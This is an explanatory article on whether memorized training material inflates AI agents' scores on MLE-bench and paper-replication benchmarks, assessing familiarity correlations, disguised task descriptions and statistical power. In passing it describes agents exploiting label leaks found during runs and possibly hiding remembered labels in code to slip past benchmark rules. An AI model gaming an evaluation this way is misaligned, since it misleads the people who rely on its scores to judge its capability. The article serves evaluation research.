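# Evidence on score inflation from memorization in machine learning engineering and replication benchmarks

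## How memorized material could raise a benchmark score

Machine learning engineering turns a dataset and a goal into a working predictive model. An engineer inspects the data, chooses a method, writes and debugs the training code, and checks the result. Several benchmarks measure how well AI agents do this work. An agent here is a large language model and a harness, the program that gives the model tools, runs its code and organizes its attempts.

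Many of these benchmarks take their tasks from finished competitions on the website Kaggle or from published machine learning papers. Such tasks are realistic and come with human results for comparison. However, language models train on public text and code, which may include the winning solutions to those competitions or the code behind those papers. A high score may then partly reflect memorized solutions and overstate how well the agent would do on a new problem.

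### Kaggle competitions and MLE-bench

In a typical Kaggle competition, the organizer publishes training data with the correct answers (labels) and test data without them. Teams train models to predict the missing labels and upload their predictions, which Kaggle scores with a metric that teams know in advance.

Kaggle divides the test set into two portions. Teams see a live score on the public portion while the competition runs, but their score on the private portion appears only at the end. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the reason: with enough submissions, a team could use the reported scores to reconstruct the test labels. The private leaderboard is therefore the better record of how good a solution was. Kaggle awards medals by rank, with thresholds that depend on the number of teams:

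| Number of teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 |
| 250–999 | Top 100 | Top 50 | Top 10, plus 1 per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10, plus 1 per 500 teams |

With 2,000 teams, for example, a team needs to finish in the top 200 for bronze, the top 100 for silver and the top 14 for gold.

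*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 finished Kaggle competitions into tasks that an agent can attempt offline. The OpenAI team started from 5,673 completed competitions, dropped Kaggle's less carefully vetted Community Competitions, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. Each task has the competition's description, its dataset, a grading program and a snapshot of the private leaderboard. The agent produces a file of predictions, and the grading program scores it locally. That score's position on the human leaderboard determines whether the attempt would have won a medal. The benchmark's main result is the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have earned at least bronze.

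Kaggle often keeps test labels secret even after a competition ends, so the team had to rebuild most of the test sets. It kept the original test set in at least four competitions whose test labels had become public. For the others, it made a new test set from part of the labeled training data, usually 10%, and withheld those labels from the agent. For the dogs-versus-cats competition, Kaggle had published 25,000 labeled photographs and 12,500 unlabeled ones. A 10% split leaves 22,500 labeled photographs for training and 2,500 for the test. The human entrants competed on different test data, so the comparison with their leaderboard is approximate.

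The agent has up to 24 hours per attempt, on a machine with one graphics processor. It can check the format of its submission file as often as it likes, but the check returns no score. Two rules bear on memorization. The agent may not view other people's solutions online, and its predictions must come from a separate model that it trains or runs, not from its own knowledge. Chan and colleagues had a language model inspect the logs and code of every medal-winning submission for violations. It flagged 14.1% of those by o1-preview, an OpenAI model, as written by hand, but human reviewers judged all the flags to be false alarms.

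In the original MLE-bench experiments, the best agent, o1-preview in a harness named AIDE, had a medal rate of 16.9%. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems had passed 60% by early 2026. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) calls MLE-bench the standard testbed in the field and reports that, with the same strong model and time budget, elaborate harnesses did no better than a minimal one. If the model accounts for most of the score, what it learned in training matters a good deal.

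*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys replication benchmarks, which apply the same idea to research papers. Some, such as PaperBench, have the agent write the code for a paper's experiments from their description. Others, such as CORE-Bench, supply the original code, and the agent has to get it running and reproduce the published results. Having memorized the researchers' repository could help an agent that has to write the code. It helps little when the repository is supplied, but the agent could still benefit from remembering the numbers in the paper.

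### Inflation as a difference from an unseen score

Three terms are easy to run together. Contamination is the presence in a model's training data of a benchmark's tasks, answers or public solutions. Memorization is the model's retention of specific material from that data, in a form it can reproduce or apply later. Score inflation is the effect on the result:

*score inflation = the score the agent gets − the score it would get on the same tasks had its model never seen material specific to them*

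Suppose an agent wins medals in 45 of the 75 competitions, a medal rate of 60%. If an otherwise identical agent, whose model had not been trained on anything about those competitions, would have won 39 medals (52%), the inflation is 8 percentage points. Contamination does not necessarily inflate the score, because a model may retain nothing of a winning solution it was trained on, or the agent may not use what the model retained, or may use it to win a medal it would have won anyway.

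The definition resembles a formal one in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). That paper measures memorization of a training example as the expected performance on it of models trained with the example, minus the expected performance of models trained without it. Researchers can estimate both terms for small models by training enough copies on different subsets of the data. Doing the same for MLE-bench would require training a frontier model a second time on the same data minus everything about the 75 competitions, which is far too expensive for one benchmark. Outside researchers also don't have the training data.

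Even with the money and the data, someone would have to decide what to remove. Jin and colleagues describe two successive competitions for AI systems that solve olympiad mathematics problems. A gold-medal notebook in the later competition reuses code from the earlier one's winning solution. A filter that deleted every page naming the earlier competition could leave that code in that notebook.

Gains from general expertise or newer tools are not score inflation, because the imagined agent that never saw the competition would have both. Knowing that an ensemble of several models usually beats a single one is general expertise, which people also learn by reading old solutions. As for tools, an agent attempting a competition from 2015 can use methods that no entrant had at the time, which may well raise its medal rate.

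The second score in the formula cannot be observed, so every test uses an observable substitute. Researchers can compare competitions that a model knows well with ones it knows less well, or the same competition with and without its identifying details. They can also look for public code in the agent's submissions, or compare tasks from before and after the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Each substitute differs from the missing score in its own way, and a test can find no effect either because there is none or because the substitute is poor.

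### Three routes from memory to score

**Recalled labels or data rows.** A model can raise its score most directly by remembering the answers. Chan and colleagues report in a footnote that GPT-4's base model, given the first few rows of Kaggle's Titanic dataset, could reproduce several more. The Titanic competition, in which beginners predict which passengers survived, is not one of the 75 in MLE-bench, but the observation shows that a model can retain Kaggle data word for word.

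Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested for such recall by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a few consecutive rows from a random place in a dataset and having them continue with the next row. A companion paper with the same main title (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 completed 194 of 250 Titanic rows exactly and GPT-4 completed 222. On Spaceship Titanic, which Kaggle released in 2022, after the models' training data ended, neither model completed any of the 250 rows exactly.

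Recall of this kind can affect accuracy. Bordt and colleagues also had the models predict labels from 20 examples in the prompt. When the researchers added slight noise to the numbers and otherwise reformatted the data, accuracy fell by an average of 6 percentage points on the memorized datasets and did not fall on the new ones. The memorized datasets were small and very famous. On two others that were also public and popular, the models could recite the opening rows but showed no sign of having memorized rows from the middle, though they may have memorized rows that the prompts failed to extract.

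**Recalled code.** Kaggle users publish their work as notebooks, which combine code with commentary. Bönisch and Losaria describe an archive of about 5.9 million notebooks with full source code, roughly 300 gigabytes. A language model that had memorized a gold-medal notebook could reproduce its data preparation, network and training settings, and the agent would only have to run them. The predictions would come from a properly trained model, and the work would look like ordinary engineering.

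**Recalled strategy.** A model may retain the idea behind a winning solution without any of its code. Jin and colleagues give the example of a competition on whether Reddit comments break forum rules, in which the test data includes rules that never occur in the training data. A good solution imitates this by holding out one rule at a time during validation. An engineer might need days to see why this matters, while a model trained on a discussion of the winning entries could propose it at once. *AgentGA* (2026), which describes an agent and its results on Kaggle tasks, mentions other material that models may have seen in training, including recipes for useful features and discussions of leaks, which are accidental clues in a dataset that give away its labels.

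Jin and colleagues also ran an experiment that gives some idea of how much strategic knowledge helps. They had an agent assemble lessons from the winning solutions and write-ups of 148 competitions, then gave the lessons to an agent working on 12 others. Its average normalized score more than doubled, rising by 123.9%. The researchers had excluded any competition that the 12 targets could have influenced, so the gain came from knowledge that carries over between tasks. For that reason, and because the agent received the lessons as text in its instructions, the experiment does not measure score inflation. It does show that agents can turn written advice into much better results, and advice drawn from the target competition's own winners would presumably help at least as much.

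### What the safeguards block

A model that had memorized the answers to a competition's original hidden test set would usually gain nothing from them, because MLE-bench rebuilds most test sets from other rows. But those rows come from the competition's public training file, which anyone could download with its labels. MLE-bench kept the original test sets for some competitions because their labels were already public. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that models may have trained on the datasets, "including our test set".

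Protection against recalled labels therefore depends mainly on the rule against hand-written predictions. This rule prohibits the method that Bordt and colleagues studied, in which the language model itself outputs the label. It would be harder to enforce against an agent that hid remembered labels in its code, for example as extra training data. To do that, the agent would have to recall many rows accurately, and researchers have shown such recall only for a few famous datasets.

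Neither safeguard prevents an agent from using recalled code or strategies. An agent can reproduce a winning pipeline from memory, train it on the new split, and submit predictions without violating either one. MLE-bench separately compares submissions with public notebooks, but it compares only the code, and Chan and colleagues concede that reuse of high-level strategies is difficult to detect. Of the ways memorization could raise a score, recalling a strategy faces the fewest obstacles and is the hardest to distinguish from general skill.

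### Memory and answers found during the run

An agent can also find answers while it works. It might find the winning write-up through a web search, or the answer in the files that came with the task. In one MLE-bench competition, the task is to predict which requests for a free pizza succeed, and a field in the data reveals the outcome. An agent that exploits this field gets an undeserved score even if the competition was not in its model's training data.

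Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish contamination that enters through training from contamination that enters during the evaluation. Four of their five types enter through training. The fifth, which they call acquired contamination, enters during the evaluation through the task files, the web or a breach of the isolation around the agent. A benchmark's designers cannot certify in advance that a run will be free of acquired contamination, because it depends on what the model does in a particular harness with particular permissions. They conclude that evaluators must record it for each run, alongside the score.

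The remedies also differ. Cutting off internet access stops an agent from looking up solutions, but the model can still recall any it memorized during training. Using only competitions from after the training cutoff addresses memorization, but an agent with a search engine can still find solutions once people have posted them.

*CoMind* (2025), which presents an agent of the same name, points out that public datasets and pretrained models may already contain the rows that MLE-bench uses for testing. An agent that downloads such a model during a run can benefit from memorized test data even if its own underlying model never memorized it. The CoMind team restricted access to public datasets for this reason.

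Published medal rates can combine all of these effects. Jin and colleagues note that some systems search the web while solving a task, and that others draw on collections of Kaggle solutions, with no report of whether the target competitions were left out. Such concerns contributed to a pause in new submissions to the MLE-bench leaderboard. The rise in medal rates from 17% to over 60% is therefore a poor guide to memorization, since better models, better harnesses and answers found during the run could all have contributed.

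### Why the size matters

Moderate inflation would do little harm for some purposes. *AgentGA* points out that two agents built on the same model share whatever that model already knew, so comparing them can still be informative. Inflation becomes a problem when someone treats the score as an absolute measure of ability.

Chan and colleagues present MLE-bench as a possible measure for the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which set out what each company will do as its models become more capable. One concern is that a model able to do AI research without human help could speed up AI development beyond the pace at which people can make it safe. If memorization accounted for 30 points of a 60% medal rate, a developer could conclude that its model was much closer to automating research than it was. If memorization accounted for only 2 points but the developer blamed it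 for the high score, the developer would underestimate the model and might leave out precautions that its real ability called for.

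## Do agents score higher on competitions the model knows better?

If memorized material raises scores, an agent should do better on competitions its model knows well than on equally hard ones it knows poorly. Chan and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-4o and did not find it. However, 75 competitions is a small sample for detecting a correlation, and their measure of what the model knows is rough.

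### The familiarity measure

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Earlier research suggests that models give higher probabilities to the tokens of documents they saw in training. Chan and colleagues therefore define a model's familiarity with a document as the average probability it gives to the document's tokens:

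*familiarity = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T*

Here T is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gives to the actual token at that position, given all the tokens before it. A four-token passage with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 has a familiarity of 0.5. A text the model could recite without error would have a familiarity close to 1.

For each competition, the team collected the main competition page and the five most popular discussion posts, which are typically the winners' accounts of their methods. *Familiarity experiment*, the notes accompanying the code, explains that they sampled up to 1,000 tokens per document to save time. A competition's familiarity is the average over its documents. The probabilities came from GPT-4o's base model, which was trained on a large body of text but has not had the further training that turns it into an assistant. The team plotted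 each competition's familiarity against GPT-4o's score on it.

### The score on the vertical axis

The plot does not use the medal rate. It uses a normalized score:

*normalized score = (agent's score − sample submission's score) / (gold threshold − sample submission's score)*

The sample submission is a placeholder file that shows entrants the required format. Suppose it gets 50% accuracy and a gold medal requires 90%. An agent that gets 80% then has a normalized score of 0.75, whether or not 80% is enough for a bronze. An attempt that yields no valid score counts as zero.

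The normalized score is more informative than the medal rate here because it separates a near miss from a complete failure. GPT-4o won medals in fewer than 9% of its attempts, so its medal rate would have been zero for most competitions.

The normalized score can also hide the kind of gain memorization would produce. In the project's repository, Chan and colleagues list three competitions in which the top score barely differs from the median. Suppose that in one such competition the sample submission scores 0.500, an ordinary entry scores 0.980, and the gold threshold is 0.988. An agent that remembered the winner's trick could go from no medal to gold while its normalized score rose only from 0.98 to 1.

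Chan and colleagues report "no positive relationship" between familiarity and performance, but give no correlation coefficient or confidence interval in the text. They conclude from this analysis and a second one with disguised task descriptions that contamination had minimal effects on their results. In slides for a 2025 conference, they were more cautious, saying that they had not been able to show effects of contamination but that it was "still a worry". The correlation evidence better supports the more cautious statement.

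### What 75 points can show

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. For a sample of 75 competitions, a standard approximation called Fisher's transformation gives a standard error of 1/√(75 − 3), or about 0.12. If the true correlation between familiarity and score were zero, 95% of samples of this size would give a coefficient between about −0.23 and 0.23. An observed coefficient of zero would also be compatible with a true correlation anywhere in that range.

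A true correlation of 0.2 would reach statistical significance only about 40% of the time, and one of 0.3 about 75% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 would require about 194 competitions. For a correlation of 0.1, it would require nearly 800, more than the 586 candidates for MLE-bench.

A correlation of 0.2 could correspond to a sizable difference in scores. Suppose normalized scores have a standard deviation of 0.35 across competitions. Agents would then score on average 0.14 higher on competitions one standard deviation above average in familiarity than on those one standard deviation below. That is 14% of the distance from the placeholder file to a gold medal.

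The test also detects inflation only if it varies with familiarity. If memory added 0.1 to the score on every competition, the correlation would stay the same. That is a real possibility because all 75 competitions were public and finished. The selection rules may have further narrowed the range of familiarity, since Chan and colleagues left out datasets widely used outside Kaggle, such as MNIST's handwritten digits, and a model would probably know those best.

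### How noise shrinks a correlation

The detection rates above assume perfect measurements. Noise in either quantity weakens the correlation that researchers observe. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that reflects real differences, and the expected result is:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of familiarity × reliability of score)*

Suppose half the variation in measured familiarity reflects real differences in what the model retained, and 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences in performance. The observed correlation would then be the true correlation multiplied by √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.59. A true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.18, and the chance of detecting it would fall from 75% to 33%.

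| True correlation | Chance of detection, perfect measures | Expected correlation with noise | Chance of detection with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 0.06 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.12 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 0.18 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 95% | 0.24 | 53% |
| 0.5 | over 99% | 0.30 | 73% |

The two reliabilities are assumptions, since Chan and colleagues estimate neither. Token sampling adds little noise. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, and the average over 1,000 tokens from each of six documents has a sampling error below 0.01.

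The choice of documents probably matters more. The post with the winning method counts for only a sixth of a competition's familiarity. If a model had memorized that post well enough to raise its value from 0.5 to 0.8 while the other five documents stayed at 0.5, familiarity would rise only to 0.55. Another competition could reach 0.55 because its posts were slightly easier to predict.

GPT-4o in the AIDE harness produced a valid submission in only 55% of attempts in the main experiment, so many of its zero scores come from crashes or badly formatted files. The repository also lists known faults in 11 of the 75 competitions, including four in which the files supplied to the agent reveal test answers or make a near-perfect score trivial. Random variation between runs may be a smaller problem, because GPT-4o attempted the benchmark 36 times in that experiment, enough to average out much of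 the variation if the plot used all of those runs.

### Familiar text and predictable text

A model can also predict a text well without having seen it. MLE-bench includes a 2019 competition on magnetic interactions between atoms in a molecule. Its page has the sentence "All deadlines are at 11:59 PM UTC on the corresponding day", which a model could have learned from other Kaggle pages. The page also shows the first rows of a submission file, numbered 2324604, 2324605 and 2324606, each followed by 0.0. Any competent model could continue that list. Both passages raise the measured familiarity without indicating that the model has seen this competition.

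*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports similar problems in checking whether models had memorized language-understanding benchmarks. In one check, the researchers hid a word in each item and asked the model Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. On tasks made of sentence pairs, it restored 43–70% of the words exactly, mostly by copying them from the other sentence. When the researchers hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%. The familiarity measure has the same weakness, because a long post repeats its column names and technical terms, and the model can copy them from the earlier text.

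The same study also checked the probabilities of each item's least likely tokens. This check gave high values for parts of a benchmark built on Wikipedia passages. The researchers concluded that the model probably knew the Wikipedia text and that the values were not a sign of exposure to the benchmark. A Kaggle page could likewise be predictable to a model trained on a lot of text about the same subject.

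*LogitTrace* (2025) defines memorization more strictly. The model must give a sequence a high likelihood, which is the only condition familiarity covers, and must also rank it above plausible alternatives by some margin.

Averaging raw probabilities also gives little weight to the tokens that carry the most information about memorization. Suppose a winner's post names an unusual type of network, and exposure to the post raises the model's probability for that name from 0.001 to 0.05. This fiftyfold increase for the post's most useful word adds only about 0.00005 to the average over 1,000 tokens, far less than ordinary words and punctuation contribute.

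Token probability carries some information about exposure. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models, of up to 344 million parameters, with known numbers of copies of a test set in their data. A single copy lowered the models' loss on that test set (their average prediction error) below what even a very large model could reach without training on it. The finding may not extend to larger models, and it contrasts with other research describing word-for-word memorization from a single exposure as an illusion. For Kaggle posts, the problem is separating any such effect of exposure from everything else that makes a text predictable.

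Chan and colleagues also measured the base model's probabilities, but the agent ran on the tuned version of GPT-4o. Tuning can make a model less likely to recite what it learned earlier, and it can add new material. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes leaks at both stages in recent models. It finds that base models reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input. It also discusses a report that Kimi K3.1 Pro shows traces of recalling hidden grading rules that were absent from its instructions. These examples come from other benchmarks, but if a developer used Kaggle solutions during tuning, the base model's probabilities would not reflect it.

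### Age, popularity and difficulty

Even a perfect measure of familiarity would not explain why a model knows some competitions better than others, and those reasons may affect the score independently of familiarity.

Older competitions have had longer to accumulate tutorials, copied notebooks and discussion. They may also be easier for an agent with modern tools, and the agents in the original study won few medals on competitions held after 2022. Age could therefore produce a positive correlation between familiarity and score even without memorization.

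Popularity could also lower an agent's score. A competition with a large prize and thousands of teams generates more public discussion, but its gold medals are harder to win. Kaggle awards gold to 0.7% of teams when 2,000 compete and to 10% when 50 compete. The same agent could have a lower normalized score in the larger competition because the gold threshold is harder to reach.

Difficulty has a large effect on results. GPT-4o won medals in 19.0% of attempts at competitions that Chan and colleagues rated low in complexity, 3.2% at those rated medium and 5.6% at those rated high. If difficulty is even moderately related to familiarity, it can cancel a real effect of memory. In the invented example below, memory adds 0.10 to the score on every well-known competition, but only a quarter of those competitions are easy, compared with half of the others.

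| | Score on easy competitions | Score on hard competitions | Share that are easy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 0.80 | 0.40 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Less known | 0.70 | 0.30 | 50% | 0.50 |

The averages are equal, so a plot of score against familiarity would show no relationship. Now suppose that memory adds nothing, and agents score 0.70 on every easy competition and 0.30 on every hard one. If half of the well-known competitions are easy but only a quarter of the others are, agents would average 0.50 on the well-known ones and 0.40 on the others. This gap would look like score inflation, but it would come entirely from difficulty. Chan and colleagues' plot does not adjust for difficulty, so the lack of a positive relationship could mean that memory had no effect or that differences in difficulty hid its effect.

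### Repeats and better designs

No one appears to have published a repeat of this analysis for a 2025 or 2026 model. *MLE-STAR* (2025), which presents a later Kaggle agent, instead checks whether the agent's solutions resemble forum posts. *AgentGA* describes the effect of prior exposure on its own comparisons as "unmeasured". Agents have since improved a great deal, and Chan and colleagues make no guarantees about models after GPT-4o.

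A repeat could improve on the original by subtracting the probabilities from a reference model, a similar model that was not trained on the documents, to correct for text that is easy to predict. Suppose GPT-4o gives one post an average probability of 0.55 and another 0.45, while the reference model gives them 0.54 and 0.35. The raw measure ranks the first post as more familiar. After subtraction the values are 0.01 and 0.10, so GPT-4o was probably trained on the second post rather than the first. A suitable reference model is hard to find, however, because a model old enough to predate the posts is usually also weaker and would predict almost any text less well.

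Researchers could also use a regression to estimate the effect of familiarity while holding difficulty fixed. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, 2023) did this for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. They modeled the share of test cases that GPT-4's code passed, using each problem's difficulty rating and how often its name appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. For the 6,738 problems released before the model's training cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of GitHub mentions multiplied the odds of passing by 1.045 (95% interval 1.039 to 1.051). For the 1,378 later problems, the factor was 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014).

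GitHub mentions did not predict success on problems released after the cutoff, which helps rule out the possibility that widely shared problems were simply easier in some way the difficulty rating missed. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the regression treats test cases as separate trials and one faulty program can fail many of them at once. Roberts and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot exclude hidden confounders. Still, their study shows that an effect of this kind can be small, since multiplying the odds of passing by 1.045 raises a 50% pass rate only to 51.1%. They had about 90 times as many problems as MLE-bench has competitions, and such an effect would almost certainly have gone unnoticed in MLE-bench's 75 competitions.

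A similar regression for MLE-bench could control for each competition's complexity rating, age, number of teams and type of task. These controls would reduce the bias from difficulty, but the sample would still be small. The regression might not require access to GPT-4o's base model, which OpenAI has not released, because the team saved the familiarity scores to a file so that users can redraw the plot without recalculating them, according to *Familiarity experiment*.

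Comparing several models on the same competitions would control for difficulty, age, popularity and the wording of the posts, which are the same for every model. Researchers could then test whether each model does unusually well on the competitions it knows unusually well compared with the other models. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, collected suitable data from about 11,000 attempts at the 75 MLE-bench tasks by agents built on six models, with 10 to 20 seeds. Five of the six models have downloadable weights, so outsiders can calculate their token probabilities. The main risk is that models trained on much the same public text know the same competitions, which would leave few differences to study.

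Audran-Reiss and colleagues used their data to study a different question, but their method is a useful model. They found a correlation of 0.57 between the variety of an agent's early ideas and its medal rate. The data points formed two clusters, one of stronger models and one of weaker ones, so general ability might have explained both the variety and the medals. They therefore tested the effect of variety directly by changing the prompts to make an agent's ideas more alike, and its performance fell.

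To run the equivalent experiment for memorization, researchers would train a copy of an open model on the winners' posts from a randomly chosen half of the competitions, then run the same agent with the original and the copy on all 75. Because of the random choice, the two halves would differ in age, difficulty and popularity only by chance. If the trained copy gained more on the selected half than on the other half, the posts would be the likely cause. *LogitTrace* already studies the signs of memorization by adding known material to a model's training, a method called controlled injection. The main obstacle for MLE-bench is computing time. One pass through the benchmark takes up to 1,800 hours on a graphics processor, and Brilliantov and colleagues note that published MLE-bench studies rarely use more than three seeds.

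## Do scores fall when the competition is disguised?

Chan and colleagues also tested for score inflation by rewriting all 75 competition descriptions to hide which competition each described. If GPT-4o does well on a competition because it recognizes it and recalls a solution, it should do worse with the rewritten description. Its medal rate was 8.5% with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. However, the experiment could have missed a sizable drop, and they do not report checking whether GPT-4o still recognized the competitions.

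Unlike the familiarity correlation, this design compares each competition with itself, so differences between competitions in age, popularity and difficulty cannot produce or hide an effect.

### The rewritten descriptions

The team wrote the obfuscated descriptions by hand, removing the competition's name, every reference to Kaggle, and any text that an agent did not strictly need. Because MLE-bench's general instructions also tell the agent that it is taking part in an offline version of Kaggle competitions, the team added an option to the AIDE harness for this experiment that hides references to Kaggle.

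GPT-4o then attempted the disguised benchmark with 10 seeds. Its medal rate was 8.4% (standard error 1.0 percentage points), compared with 8.5% (standard error 0.6) with the original descriptions. Chan and colleagues found no significant difference, and reason that the score should have fallen if GPT-4o relied on "naively regurgitating solutions to familiar problems".

### How large a drop the experiment could have missed

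If the errors in the two medal rates are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.6² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The measured drop is 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from about −2.2 to 2.4 points, where a negative value means that agents did better with the disguised descriptions. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a drop of 2.4 points, which is 28% of the original score, or 1.8 of the about 6.4 medals GPT-4o won per pass through the 75 competitions. The true drop would have to be about 3.3 points, taking the medal rate from 8.5% to 5.2%, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

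An uncertainty of 2.4 points looks small mainly because GPT-4o's score was small. It is 28% of that score, and an agent with a medal rate of 60% would lose 17 points if its score fell by the same proportion. A better agent might not lose the same proportion, but a 2024 result for GPT-4o is little evidence either way.

These standard errors come from variation between seeds, so they indicate how much the medal rates would change if the team reran the same agent on the same 75 competitions with the same rewrites. They leave out variation between competitions, which matters for conclusions about Kaggle competitions in general. If the true effect of the disguise varied between competitions with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would add a standard error of 10/√75, or about 1.2 points, and widen the interval to between −3.1 and 3.3.

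They also leave out variation in the rewriting. Each competition had one obfuscated description, and a different writer might have kept a helpful detail or cut a confusing one.

Disguising many of the competitions could not have lowered their medal rates, which were already zero. In the main experiment, GPT-4o with AIDE won no medals in 11 of the 19 competition categories, including image segmentation, object detection and forecasting. The test therefore depends on a minority of the 75 competitions, mostly those involving tabular data, image classification, audio or other signals. The normalized score from the familiarity analysis would have been more sensitive, but Chan and colleagues report only medal rates for the disguised runs.

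### What the disguise removed and what it kept

Chan and colleagues publish both the original and obfuscated descriptions for one competition, the 2019 Kaggle contest on magnetic interactions between atoms (champs-scalar-coupling). The obfuscated version omits the name of the host (a group of chemists and mathematicians at four British universities), the explanation of how the measurements help researchers study molecules, the deadlines and prizes, the formula for the metric, and a citation with the competition's title.

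Much of what remains is copied word for word from the original. The agent must still predict a column called `scalar_coupling_constant`. The data still includes `mulliken_charges.csv`, `magnetic_shielding_tensors.csv` and `scalar_coupling_contributions.csv`, each with its original explanation, and the sample submission keeps its original row numbers. A person who had entered the competition would recognize it immediately, and so might a model trained on the competition page or a few of the notebooks that load those files.

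The team chose this example arbitrarily, and other competitions may have fewer giveaways. But some are hard to disguise even with careful editing. MLE-bench includes the Vesuvius Challenge, in which entrants look for ink in ancient scrolls, and any description clear enough to work from would identify it.

The rewrite also removed some information that an honest engineer could use. The original warns that several of the extra files, including the one with the charges, cover only the molecules in the training set. The obfuscated version lists the files without this warning, so an agent could build its model on them and discover later that it has no such data for the test molecules. The obfuscated version also omits the remark that the strength of an interaction depends on the electrons and chemical bonds between the two atoms, which hints at which features to construct.

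On the other hand, the shorter text may be easier to follow. A small experiment by Trofimova, Shamina and colleagues (2025), in *ML2B*, suggests that the wording of a task can affect results independently of memory. They ran DeepSeek-Reasoner in AIDE on 10 competitions, three times with MLE-bench's obfuscated description of each and three times with their own more structured one. The structured descriptions gave better scores on 5 of the 10 competitions. All 30 runs with them produced a working result, while 5 of the 30 runs with the obfuscated descriptions failed.

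Trofimova and colleagues conclude that clear descriptions help "without enabling memorization-based shortcuts". Their experiment does not support the claim about memorization, because it compares two rewrites and never uses the original Kaggle text. The difference in failures between the rewrites is also borderline, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Still, if wording can make a run fail, the disguise in MLE-bench could have raised or lowered GPT-4o's failure rate, which could have offset an effect of memory.

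### Did GPT-4o still recognize the competitions?

The test works only if the disguise keeps GPT-4o from recognizing the competition. Otherwise, the model could use the same memories as before, and its score would stay the same however much it depended on them. An unchanged score could therefore mean either that the model was not relying on memory or that the rewrite did not stop it from doing so. Only a separate check can distinguish these explanations, and Chan and colleagues report none.

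If the disguise blocked only half of whatever help GPT-4o got from memory, and had no other effect, a drop of up to 2.4 points would be compatible with inflation of up to 4.8 points, more than half of the 8.5% medal rate. If it blocked only a quarter, inflation could be as high as 9.6 points. That exceeds the medal rate itself, so the experiment would set no limit on inflation.

Finance researchers have started to measure the same problem. When they test whether language models can pick stocks using historical data, a model may remember what happened to a company next. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a trading benchmark that replaces stock symbols and dates with aliases. The researchers asked ten models to identify the stock and the date in 200 masked cases. The best model included the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, compared with about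 1.7% for five random guesses among the 300 stocks in the index. No model got both the stock and the approximate date in more than 1.5% of cases. The masking was not perfect, but it blocked most recognition.

Removing company names from news stories was a much less effective disguise. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports that commercial models given such stories picked the right company from four candidates in 62% to 74% of cases. A guess based only on how often each candidate appears in the news would be right 28% of the time. Drug approvals and store counts were enough to identify a company. An obfuscated competition description that keeps the filename `mulliken_charges.csv` looks more like these news stories than like a list of aliased prices.

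The way researchers test for recognition also affects what they find. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a check that searched the models' ordinary answers for the name of a dataset, its paper or its authors, and notes that a model could recognize a source without mentioning it. A direct question is more sensitive. For MLE-bench, researchers could show a model each disguised description and ask it to choose the original from four competitions on similar subjects. That would take 75 short questions per model, and very little compute compared with one pass through the benchmark.

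A model that passed this quiz would not necessarily have an inflated score, because it might identify a competition without having memorized anything useful for winning it. But the experiment would not be evidence against inflation for the competitions the model identified.

Zhu and colleagues' results also show why a score may be too coarse a measure, since the mask changed how the agents reasoned but left returns nearly the same. When one model saw a real stock symbol, it called the stock a "defensive blue-chip" and recommended buying more. Given the same numbers without the symbol, it declined to trade in all 25 cases. Yet in the study's main setting, where the agent could look up market data, the most closely examined model had a median return of −2.1% with real names and dates and −1.8% without them. GPT-4o's similar medal rates could likewise hide different solutions, which comparing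 the code from the original and disguised runs would reveal.

### Lighter and heavier disguises for data tables

Earlier in 2024, Bordt and colleagues studied recall of data rows using a more systematic set of disguises. They had models predict labels directly, which MLE-bench forbids, so the size of the effect they found does not carry over to MLE-bench. Their design is more useful than their effect size, because it varies the strength of the disguise and includes datasets that the models had not memorized.

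Each dataset appeared in four formats. The original format reproduced the file exactly and told the model where it came from. The perturbed format still gave the source but slightly changed individual digits and altered names and other unique identifiers. The task format also rounded the numbers, renamed the columns without changing their meaning (“BMI” became “Body mass index”), and no longer named the dataset. The statistical format removed the meaning altogether by renaming the columns X1, X2 and so on, replacing categories with codes, and putting every number on a common scale.

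GPT-4's accuracy in each format was as follows:

| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96% | 82% | 80% | 65% |
| Adult (income) | 81% | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| Diabetes | 74% | 73% | 73% | 62% |
| Wine | 96% | 95% | 87% | 90% |
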